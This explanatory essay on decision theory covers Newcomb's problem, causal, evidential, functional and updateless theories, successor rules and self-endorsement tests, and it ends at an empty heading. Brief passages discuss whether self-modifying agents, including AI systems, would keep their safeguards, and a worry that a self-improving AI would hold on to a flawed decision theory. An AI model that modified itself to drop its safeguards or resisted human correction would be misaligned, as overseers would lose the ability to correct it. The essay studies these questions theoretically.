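# Whether switching to a successor decision theory preserves what motivated the switch

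## Decision theories, their successors, and what each is valued for

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given what an agent believes and wants. Causal decision theorists, who hold one of the leading positions, think a choice is rational if it causes the best expected outcome. Suppose one of them learns that next week a reliable predictor will offer her money on terms that favor people who decide differently. If she uses causal decision theory (CDT) to choose how to decide from now on, she finds that she would rather be one of those people. She then has to ask which theory to adopt, and whether adopting it would give her both the money those people get and whatever made her a causal decision theorist in the first place.

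### Newcomb's problem

The predictor's offer is known as Newcomb's problem, after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) credits Robert Nozick with introducing it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent facing a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in B if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take B alone.

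| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever box B holds, two-boxing leaves the agent with $1,000 more than taking B alone. She cannot change the prediction, because it has already been made. But B is nearly always full for people who take it alone and nearly always empty for people who take both, which looks like an excellent reason to take only B.

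According to Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with Newcomb, Nozick saw Newcomb's problem as a clash between two principles that game theorists accept. One is to maximise expected utility. The other, dominance, is to prefer an option that does better than its rival whatever else happens. Nozick also observed that almost everybody finds the answer perfectly clear, but that they split about evenly over what it is. Newcomb himself said he would take only box B.

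Not every two-boxer relies on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells present counterexamples to the causal dominance principle but still defend two-boxing, using a principle that ties rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. Refuting the dominance argument would therefore not be enough to show that two-boxing is wrong.

A two-boxer can even envy a one-boxer. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* reproduces a passage in which the causal decision theorist James Joyce illustrates this with two characters. Irene is rich because she is the type who refuses the extra $1,000, while Rachel takes it and is not rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the refusing type, but she denies that this makes refusing rational. She wishes she had Irene's options, but nothing she does now will give her those. On Joyce's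 account, then, a causal decision theorist can consistently want to be a different sort of person. This raises the question of successor theories, because Rachel could act on her wish if she had a week's notice.

### One formula, three ways of supposing an action

The main rivals agree on a general recipe: for each available action, estimate how good things would be if one did it, and do the action with the highest figure. Yudkowsky and Soares write it like this, drawing on earlier work by Gibbard and Harper:

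$$EU(a)=\sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\,x)\; U(o_j)$$

Here *a* is an action, the *o*ⱼ are the possible outcomes, *U* assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and *x* is everything she has observed. *P*(*a* ↪ *o*ⱼ; *x*) is the probability that outcome *o*ⱼ comes about on the supposition that she does *a* after observing *x*. The sum weights the value of each outcome by that probability. The theories differ only in how they interpret the hooked arrow, which stands for the "if" in "if I did *a*". Joyce had already described the two older theories this way, as sharing an account of value but differing over the standpoint from which an agent should assess her possible actions.

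Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a choice is rational if learning that one had made it would be the best news. Its "if" is ordinary conditional probability, with the vertical bar meaning "given that":

$$EU_{\mathrm{EDT}}(a)=\sum_{j} P(o_j \mid x, a)\; U(o_j)$$

The agent adds the news of her own action to her evidence and asks how likely each outcome then is. Given that she one-boxes, B is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, the figure is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes B alone. (The exception is an agent already certain that she will two-box. For her, one-boxing has probability zero, and she has nothing to condition on.)

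Causal decision theorists object that good news is the wrong thing to aim at. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they want expected utility to track an act's efficacy and not its auspiciousness. One standard way to write their "if" borrows an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

$$EU_{\mathrm{CDT}}(a)=\sum_{j} P(o_j \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

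As well as probabilities, the agent now needs a graph, *G*, whose arrows run from causes to effects. The operation do(Act = *a*) sets her action to *a*, recomputes everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The contents of B are not downstream of her action, so the probability that B is full has the same value, *p*, whichever action she considers. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. She therefore takes both boxes whatever *p* is. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she usually gets $1,000.

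Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third "if". In functional decision theory (FDT), one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision function wherever that function is computed or predicted:

$$EU_{\mathrm{FDT}}(a)=\sum_{j} P(o_j \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a))\; U(o_j)$$

The underlined expression is a variable in the agent's model of the world that represents the result of the calculation she is performing, using her probabilities *P*, her graph *G* and her observations *x*. The graph must now record logical as well as causal dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if we imagine one correctly displaying a different sum, we should not imagine the other still displaying 7336. A good predictor is related to the agent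 in roughly the same way. When she supposes that her decision function outputs "one-box", she changes both the act and the prediction in her model, and so calculates an expected $990,000 for one-boxing against $11,000 for two-boxing.

These figures match the evidential theorist's, but the functional theorist reaches them by different reasoning, and the two disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while people without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The evidential theorist abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The causal theorist smokes because abstaining cannot remove a lesion. The functional theorist also smokes, because the lesion does not compute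 or model her decision, so she holds it fixed when she imagines deciding otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the example is confused, partly because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires, and they would like philosophers to stop using it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) replaces it with a case about a blackmail letter.

The three formulas give different numbers only in Newcomblike problems, where something that matters correlates with the agent's choice without being caused by it.

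The third formula is also the least finished. An agent has only one possible output for a given input, so imagining a different output means imagining a logical impossibility, and no one has a general account of how to do that. Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The right graph seems obvious in Newcomb's problem, but in other cases an advocate of FDT may be relying on intuition about which things would vary together.

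### Choosing a policy instead of an action

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, changes what the agent chooses. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make. She ranks whole policies by how good they looked before any observation came in, and then does whatever the winner assigns to the observation she has actually made:

$$\pi^{*}=\underset{\pi}{\mathrm{argmax}}\sum_{j} P(\pi \hookrightarrow o_j)\; U(o_j), \qquad \text{action taken}=\pi^{*}(x)$$

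The symbol π ranges over policies, "argmax" picks the one with the highest sum, and *x* no longer appears inside the sum. What the agent has seen selects an entry from the policy but plays no part in choosing it. (The hooked arrow is still there, so an updateless theorist also owes an account of how to suppose that she follows a policy.)

Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem shows the difference. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor filled B if and only if she expected the agent to take only B on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees $1,000,000 in B. The causal theorist compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for B alone and takes both. The evidential theorist also takes both, because she can already see what is in B and her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents. The updateless theorist instead compares four policies, and with a predictor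 who is right 99% of the time their values are as follows.

| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take B alone | take both | $990,010 |
| take B alone | take B alone | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take B alone | $10,010 |

She follows the first and leaves behind $1,000 that she can see. Causal and evidential theorists rarely get the chance to do better than her, because the predictor foresees what they would do and nearly always leaves their box empty.

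Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's UDT. As in UDT, the observation enters the FDT formula above only as an input to the decision function, and an agent who follows the formula also leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, though they say the choice of version matters only in certain problems with several agents. Arbital states FDT in that form and calls the whole family "logical decision theory".

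### The "son of" operator

An agent can treat the choice of a decision rule as one more decision. Let *R* be the set of rules she could adopt. If she follows theory *X*, she will choose the rule that *X* ranks highest:

$$\text{son-of-}X=\underset{r \in R}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; EU_X(\text{adopt } r)$$

An agent who follows a decision theory *X* can use it to choose which rule to follow from now on. The rule she would choose is the successor of *X*, and she switches when she replaces *X* with it. The "son of" operator takes a theory and returns its successor, so son-of-CDT is the rule a causal decision theorist would choose. If the agent would choose *X* itself, *X* is reflectively consistent, meaning that its followers approve of continuing to follow it.

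In Rachel's case, a week before the predictor makes her prediction, adopting a rule will causally affect what the predictor finds when she studies Rachel. By purely causal reasoning, becoming a reliable one-boxer is worth $990,000 and remaining a two-boxer $11,000, so Rachel should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the change. If she first hears of the problem after the predictor has left, the same reasoning makes a two-boxing rule worth $1,000 more. What son-of-CDT does therefore depends on when the switch took place, and its full rule takes some working out. This difficulty applies to successors in general, because a description like "son-of-*X*" specifies a rule only by the theory that selects it. Anyone who wants to know how its followers behave must first solve the decision problem that *X* poses about rules.

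It also matters what "following a theory" means. Yudkowsky and Soares note that one can read the evidential formula as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice on how to picture the alternatives, or as an algorithm that a person or machine could run. These readings reflect a distinction, familiar from ethics, between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes a decision rational, however it was reached, while a decision procedure is the process an agent uses to reach it. For example, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness and still advise people against calculating happiness every time they act.

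CDT as a criterion can likewise advise against using CDT as a procedure. Rachel's act of switching, a week ahead, satisfies the causal criterion because it causes the best expected outcome. Her one-boxing a week later does not, because the contents of the box are already fixed and taking both would have got her $1,000 more. A causal decision theorist can accept both statements and conclude that it was rational for Rachel to make herself act irrationally. Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing when it advises agents not to use it as their decision procedure, and they disagree about whether that is a defect. Many causal decision theorists would readily grant that agents should run a one-boxing procedure, but this does not by itself show that one-boxing is rational.

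### What people want from a decision theory

Five properties do most of the work in arguments for and against switching.

FDT and UDT are valued chiefly for their high payoffs in Newcomblike problems. Evidential theorists were the first to argue from payoffs, asking "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks this argument fails to vindicate them because their success in Newcomb's problem does not generalise. Advocates of FDT claim success over a wider range of problems. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, they judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. The usual reply is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. A predictor could also enrich only those who pick the first option in alphabetical order, but that would not make choosing alphabetically rational.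 Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor rewards a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do. Causal theorists have a narrower idea of a fair test. According to Arbital, they count a problem as fair if the results depend on the agent's physical act alone, and not on anyone's prediction of it. Each side does well by its own standard of fairness, so comparing payoffs will not by itself persuade the other.

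The best case for CDT is that it follows Don't Make Things Worse, the principle that a decision certain to make things worse is not rational. A one-boxer leaves behind $1,000 that she could have had whatever B contained, and in the transparent version she can see what B contains when she does so. The principle is hard to state neutrally because "worse" means worse than what would have happened otherwise, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that what would have happened otherwise depends on how we suppose a different action. On their way of supposing it, a one-boxer who took both boxes would probably have found B empty. Whether CDT satisfies the principles that motivated it is also disputed. In an abstract listed on PhilArchive, the philosopher Arif Ahmed claims to have found a case in which every existing formulation of CDT violates them.

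Another valued property is self-endorsement, which people usually cite in favour of FDT and UDT and against CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. They report that some causal theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that CDT does not and regard the resulting inconsistency over time as rational. How to test for self-endorsement is a separate question, but having the property cannot be enough to make a theory correct. Arbital gives the example of alphabetical decision theory, which endorses itself because "alphabetical" comes before "causal" and "logical".

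Advocates of FDT also value it because its followers don't need to precommit. A causal decision theorist who expects the predictor might pay an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot her unless she leaves box A behind. According to Arbital, if she later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, she will pay another $100 to do so, even though she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty. Such arrangements require money and foresight, and they don't help with problems she didn't expect. A functional decision theorist acts as she would have bound herself to act. Adopting a successor theory is itself a precommitment, perhaps the most general one available, so a causal theorist who switches doesn't need the assistant for future predictions, though she must still see the need to switch in time.

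Several of these theories are valued for their simplicity. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts it as an advantage of EDT that expected utilities are often easier and more intuitive to compute. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a single rule that needs no adjustment from problem to problem. CDT is also fairly simple. Son-of-CDT is less so, because its followers treat a correlation differently depending on whether it arose before or after the switch. Arbital likens such a rule to a theory of evidence that says to weigh every claim by the ordinary standards, except for claims made by Fred from accounting, which one should always believe. A causal decision theorist can answer that her criterion is as simple as before and only the procedure it recommends is complicated. Whether that answer is satisfying depends on what one thinks a decision theory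 is a theory of.

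## How a decision theory is tested for endorsing itself

To test whether a decision theory endorses itself, we imagine one of its followers choosing which rule to use from now on, and see whether she keeps the one she has. Her answer depends on the details of the choice, so we have to fix four things first:

1. What she wants. Her preferences stay the same whichever rule she adopts.
2. Which decision problems she expects to face, and how likely she thinks each of them is.
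3. Which rules she could adopt, with her present rule among them.
4. When she chooses, and in particular whether anyone has already predicted what she will do.

She then works out what she would do in each problem under each rule and judges the results by her current theory. The theory passes if her current rule comes first or ties for first.

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives an exact version of this test. His running example is a patient who has one of two illnesses and must choose between two medicines. The first medicine is worth 9 to her if she has illness 1 and 3 if she has illness 2, while the second is worth 0 and 10 respectively. She is 40% confident that she has illness 1, so the first medicine has an expected utility of 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 and the second has 6. If she maximises expected utility, she takes the second. If she follows Maximin, which picks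 the option with the best worst outcome, she takes the first.

Now suppose she has to pick a rule before she picks a medicine. Each rule passes the test by its own standard. If she judges rules by expected utility, maximising it is worth 6 to her and Maximin 5.4, so she stays a maximiser. If she judges them by their worst outcomes, Maximin guarantees her 3 and maximising expected utility guarantees her nothing, so she stays with Maximin.

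Pettigrew then drops the assumption that the agent knows which problem is coming. Let *D* range over the problems she might face, let μ be her probability distribution over them, and let *T*(*D*)(*s*ᵢ) be the utility of whatever rule *T* picks in problem *D* when the world is in state *s*ᵢ. Leaving aside how she breaks ties, his theorem says that for every rival rule *T*:

$$\int_D \sum_i P(s_i)\,\mathrm{EU}(D)(s_i)\,d\mu \;\ge\; \int_D \sum_i P(s_i)\,T(D)(s_i)\,d\mu$$

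In each problem, an expected utility maximiser picks the option that is best by her own probabilities. No rival rule can do better by that measure in any single problem, so none can do better on average.

Some theories don't endorse themselves. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious agent give extra weight to bad outcomes, for example by squaring the probability of doing better than the worst case. Pettigrew calculated how an agent who squares this probability would rate other exponents if she thought all two-option problems equally likely. She preferred exponents between about 1.2 and 2 to her own exponent of 2, so she would choose to be a little less cautious.

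Pettigrew's theorem covers only Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which the state of the world is independent of what the agent chooses. He leaves the causal and evidential versions open. Newcomb's problem shows why they need separate treatment. If the predictor has not yet made its prediction, the rule an agent adopts affects what goes into box B. A rival rule can then win by changing the state of the world, which is how CDT fails to endorse itself.

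### Consistency over time, consistency on reflection, and stability

An agent is dynamically consistent if she still wants to carry out her plan when the time comes, as long as nothing has happened that the plan didn't allow for. The causal decision theorist who hires a gunman to make her one-box, and later pays to send him away, is not dynamically consistent. Her values are the same at both times, but the prediction has now been made and she can no longer affect it. If the predictor foresaw all this, her two payments of $100 leave her with $800.

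Reflective consistency is about whether an agent would keep her decision rule. An agent who can foresee that she will abandon her plans has a reason to replace the rule that will make her do so, so dynamic and reflective inconsistency often occur together. But an agent who has never abandoned a plan can still be reflectively inconsistent. If she expected a predictor to reward agents who choose alphabetically, she would rather use a different rule.

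Reflective stability is more demanding than reflective consistency. According to Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability*, an agent is stable "in some regard" if she would only build successors that think as she does in that regard. His contrasting case is a satisficer, an agent who accepts any option that is good enough. Suppose her threshold is 10, and she expects 12 if she remains a satisficer and 20 if she becomes a maximiser. She would approve of either, since both figures are above her threshold. She is reflectively consistent because she is content to stay as she is, but she isn't stable because she is equally content to become a maximiser. An agent who cares only about the number of paperclips in the world is stable in her goal, since a successor with any other goal would make fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky adds that he does not mean "stable" as praise.

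A causal decision theorist who expects to meet predictors lacks even the weaker property.

### Self-recommending rules

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) traces the idea of testing whether a decision theory endorses itself to a 1982 paper by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Skyrms called a sequence of decision problems a "world", and the question of which decision theory to adopt for that sequence the "world decision problem". He observed that a rule might recommend itself for some worlds and a conflicting rule for others.

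Meacham calls a decision rule self-recommending from a perspective if the comprehensive strategies its followers would actually carry out are among those the rule ranks best from that perspective. A comprehensive strategy assigns an available act to every decision problem, and a perspective is a set of probabilities together with a set of utilities.

Meacham doesn't expect a good decision rule to recommend itself from every perspective. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that she will forget this before she can bet on it, would rather always bet on heads. Someone who values happiness now but expects to value only money later would prefer her future self to follow a different rule. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar would do best to go there and not drink, but she should stay at home if she expects to give in. None of these cases is evidence of a fault in the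 person's decision theory, so he considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs in the standard way, keep their utilities, and almost certainly follow their rule.

Even then, evidential and causal decision theory both fail. The evidential theorist fails when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. She would take both boxes after seeing inside them, but beforehand she can tell that people who always take one box do far better.

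A causal decision theorist would also want a different rule in some problems that aren't Newcomblike. In Meacham's example, which has no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster so that he finishes in two minutes. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any given piece leaves her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't make the difference between a finite number and an infinite one. So she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. By her own causal standard, a rule that made her stop after a hundred pieces would have been worth almost 1.

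Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who devised the apple case, blame the disaster on Eve's inability to bind herself to a plan. Meacham agrees that both theories recommend themselves in these examples if we consider only agents who can bind themselves. But he thinks that giving Eve this ability puts her in a different and easier problem, and doesn't show how she should act in the original one. Some rules also avoid the disaster without binding. Under his "cohesive decision theory", for example, an agent should do whatever she would have bound herself to do, judging by her initial probabilities and utilities. Yudkowsky and Soares list his paper among the forerunners of FDT.

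### Which problems should count?

Meacham compares strategies, so two rules that always lead to the same acts count as equally good. If we allow problems in which the outcome depends on the method of choosing as well as the act, every theory will recommend replacing itself in some of them. A functional decision theorist who expects to meet the predictor who makes alphabetical choosers rich would, if she could, start choosing alphabetically. If she expected a mind reader to give $1,000,000 to every follower of EDT, she would switch to EDT. The test is therefore informative only if it excludes some problems.

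Yudkowsky and Soares leave out decision problems they call unfair. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair and the alphabet problem isn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the idea is hard to formalise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their imaginary functional decision theorist, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on what people do, yet Fiona always loses and a causal theorist may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare her result with that of a causal theorist who has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they don't know how to make such substitutions in general.

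Schwarz doubts that the distinction between fair and unfair problems serves Yudkowsky and Soares's purpose. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon gives a million to anyone it believes to have a two-boxing disposition, just as the demon in Newcomb's problem gives a million to one-boxers. He finds the two cases completely analogous. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that it is unfair to punish an agent in one problem for what she would do in another. But the demon in Newcomb's problem also has to go by the agent's disposition, because she hasn't acted yet when it fills the boxes. To count Newcomb's problem as fair and Newcomb's Revenge as unfair, they need a principled way to say which dispositions belong to the problem at hand.

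With the restriction in place, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems". They illustrate this with a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a secret, costing Fiona $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer predicts people perfectly and starts the program only when expecting to be paid. They argue that even if the demand had arrived anyway, Fiona wouldn't want to become a causal decision theorist for just long enough to pay, because when she imagines functional decision theorists making that switch, she imagines blackmailers foreseeing it and targeting her more often.

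This argument covers only a single case. Yudkowsky and Soares also report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, which is some evidence, though it comes from the theory's inventors. A proof would need a formal definition of fairness and a general account of what to hold fixed when supposing that a decision function has a different output, and they have neither. They say they don't yet know whether FDT is optimal, or how to define optimality formally.

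"Stable" also seems too strong for their argument. In a fair problem, any rule that reliably leads to the same acts earns the same money, so Fiona would not object to a successor that looked up her answers in an enormous table instead of calculating them. At most, she would insist on a successor that *behaves* as she does. The blackmail example supports reflective consistency, the weaker of the two properties.

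### Theorems about agents who trust themselves

There are some proofs for a close relative of FDT. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent is not motivated to change them. They divide an agent into moments, one for each decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one, given the chance. They are partly interested in whether an AI system would keep its safeguards, but they also propose tiling as a condition of rationality, arguing that a theory whose followers would switch to another is in some sense inconsistent. They call the condition strict, and note that CDT fails it in Newcomb's problem.

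Earlier work on tiling studied agents who act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, makes it very hard for such an agent to trust a successor that reasons the same way. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle disappears for agents who reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on that.

Their theorems are about UDT, which exists in two versions. In UDT 1.1 the agent picks a whole policy at once. In the earlier UDT 1.0, she picks only her response to the observation *o* in front of her, though she still uses the probabilities she had before observing anything:

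$$\text{UDT 1.1:}\;\; \pi^*=\underset{\pi}{\mathrm{argmax}}\;E(u\mid \pi^*=\pi) \qquad\quad \text{UDT 1.0:}\;\; \pi^*(o)=\underset{a}{\mathrm{argmax}}\;E(u\mid \pi^*(o)=a)$$

Here *u* is utility, *E* is expected value, and π\* inside the brackets is the agent's own name for whatever policy she turns out to have.

Some of the available acts are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond in a particular way to some other observation. Each has a sham version that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to solder its circuits. For any policy π, the effective policy eff(π) replaces each self-modification with its sham and adds the responses that the real one would have forced. It produces the same outward behaviour as π without any self-modification. Demski and colleagues use effective policies to define a version of fairness called Policy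 Fairness, which holds when any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

Their first theorem follows almost immediately. Any policy that involves self-modification has an effective policy that involves none and, by Policy Fairness, is worth exactly as much. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify herself.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent has settled everything in one calculation and so has no later decision-maker to trust. They want a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

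UDT 1.0 looks more suitable because its followers make one decision at a time, but this can leave them badly coordinated with themselves. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets her first choice before making the second. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If she starts out thinking that she probably presses red the other time, she presses red this time too, and may end up with only $5. She would then have a reason to switch to UDT 1.1.

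The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if a policy looks at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act it prescribes also looks at least as good as hers. Given this assumption and Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. Demski and colleagues call this assumption of theirs "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes her decisions are good, which is what they hoped to explain.

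For the third theorem they replace both premises with five more detailed ones:

- Each self-modification changes one response, and can't force a further self-modification.
- A self-modification is worth the same as its sham would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- The agent knows that she follows UDT 1.0, though not which acts this will lead to.
- She expects the response that looks best to her by itself to be the one that also belongs to the best pair of responses.
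- She values leaving that response to her own future calculation at least as highly as she would if she already knew the answer.

The proof starts with an arbitrary self-modification. By the second premise, the modification is worth no more than its sham combined with the forced response. That combination is worth no more than the best available pair of responses. By the last two premises, that pair is worth no more than a good act now followed by whatever response the agent's own rule produces later. The agent knows she will be using that rule, so she can get this value without modifying herself.

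This agent does trust a later self whose acts she can't predict. The last premise is very demanding, however. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. The limits on self-modification are also severe, and the proof requires an agent who can reason about her own expectations without running into paradox.

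All three theorems show that the agent doesn't *strictly* prefer to change, so she may be indifferent. They establish a form of reflective consistency, but don't show that she would reject a successor of another kind. They also don't prove the claim about FDT, because Demski and colleagues use ordinary conditional expectations, while Yudkowsky and Soares intervene on the output of a decision function.

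Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches, and their claims about more realistic agents are conjecture. Such an agent hasn't worked out all the consequences of her beliefs, and her opinions before she has had time to think could be almost anything, so she would be unwise to bind herself to them. Demski and colleagues suspect that extra coherence conditions on such agents' beliefs would lead to a tiling theorem, but they don't have one yet.

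### Many rules can pass

Passing the test is weak evidence for a theory, because many rules can pass. The patient with two medicines would keep Maximin if she already followed it. Maximin also passes in Pettigrew's general version, but only by tying with every other rule. Any rule might face a problem in which every option yields the minimum, so all rules have the same worst case. The theory that any available option is permissible passes too, since it permits adopting itself. Pettigrew therefore uses the test only to eliminate theories. Whether failing the test refutes a theory is a separate dispute.

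Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, describes the same pattern in goals and beliefs. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he cares about the people he would then kill. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it care about people. Agents with different starting probabilities would each want successors who share theirs. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of decision theories, and that son-of-CDT and UDT both seem reflectively consistent. His concern is that a self-improving AI would correct a mistake about physics but not a bad decision theory that endorses itself. Paul Christiano replied that designers could build a system that defers to human judgment on such questions, and so wouldn't hold on to the decision theory it started with.

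In a 2018 exchange with Michael Cohen, Yudkowsky claimed that a causal decision theorist who keeps improving her rule will not end up with FDT. He said that causal theorists build "weird reflectively consistent agents", which he labelled son-of-CDT, rather than followers of logical decision theory. Cohen doubted that a later opponent could define which agents count as son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky answered that it is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, and that causal theorists should converge on it. Cohen replied that it "could be literally anything", since what a causal theorist would choose depends on facts such as which adversaries she is likely to meet. Cohen's point holds at least when the expected problems vary. CDT does rank the candidates once the expected problems, the agent's preferences, the available rules and the time of choice are fixed, but a causal theorist who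 expects different adversaries may rank them differently. For Yudkowsky to be right about convergence, her choice must be much the same across all the situations she might realistically expect, and he didn't argue for that in the exchange.

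## When the prediction or the copying is still to come

A causal decision theorist's successor theory is easiest to work out when she expects a single Newcomblike problem and none of it has happened yet. Suppose she knows that a predictor will examine her tomorrow and then set out the two boxes of Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. Today she can irreversibly choose the rule she will follow when she reaches the boxes.

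### Newcomb's problem before the predictor looks

She faces Rachel's choice with a less accurate predictor. Her rule will causally affect both what she does at the boxes and what the predictor puts in box B, so she has to work out both for each rule.

| Rule she adopts today | Predictor right (90%) | Predictor wrong (10%) | Causal expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
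| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

Becoming a one-boxer is worth $799,000 more than staying a two-boxer, so she should pay at most that much for the change. An evidential theorist would calculate the same two figures even standing in front of the boxes, but the causal theorist does so only before the examination.

The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate for this result to hold. If its accuracy is *q*, switching gains her (2*q* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive for any *q* above 0.5005. She also doesn't have to be sure that the predictor hasn't examined her yet. A one-boxing rule costs her $1,000 if it has and gains her $799,000 if it hasn't, so she should adopt the rule if she thinks the chance that the examination is still to come is greater than 1 in 800.

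She expects to gain from adopting the rule, even though she will regard every application of it as a mistake, because adopting it changes her disposition. As Pruss (2010) points out, a two-boxer who would have got less by taking one box on this occasion would still have got a lot more if she had been disposed to take one box in cases like this.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. On his view, committing means turning her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, and the automaton isn't deciding anything when it takes box B. A rational agent can therefore end up one-boxing, though she can't rationally decide to one-box. If he is right, she gets the money without breaking Don't Make Things Worse, since that principle applies only to decisions.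 But she gets only a fixed response to a problem she foresaw, not a new decision theory. To deal with problems she hasn't foreseen in detail, her successor would have to do some reasoning of its own.

### An agent that expects to meet its copy

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, look for that reasoning in a second example, which has no predictor. A computer program that follows CDT can rewrite its own decision rule. Someone is about to copy it, and the program and its copy will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cares only about its own payoff:

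| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the program enters the game still following CDT, it and its copy will both defect, and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will cooperate too, and it will get 2. The rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT favours it. Once the copy exists, this reasoning no longer supports the rewrite.

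The table also contains a 3, which the program would get if it defected while its copy cooperated. No single rule can produce that outcome if the two players are identical, deterministic and in identical circumstances. But if each could see a label showing whether it was the original or the copy, a program that cared only about what happened to the original would do best to adopt, before the copying, the rule "defect if you are the original, cooperate if you are the copy". Without such labels, cooperation is the best available rule because the players are symmetric. CDT has no general preference for cooperative successors.

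The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it is prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will match one's move 90% of the time. For a causal theorist who can still choose the rule the copy will inherit, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. She would stop wanting to switch only if the chance of a match fell to 75%. Copying therefore has to be much more reliable than prediction had to be in Newcomb's problem, where the prize was a thousand times the amount she gave up.

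### The rule that CDT selects

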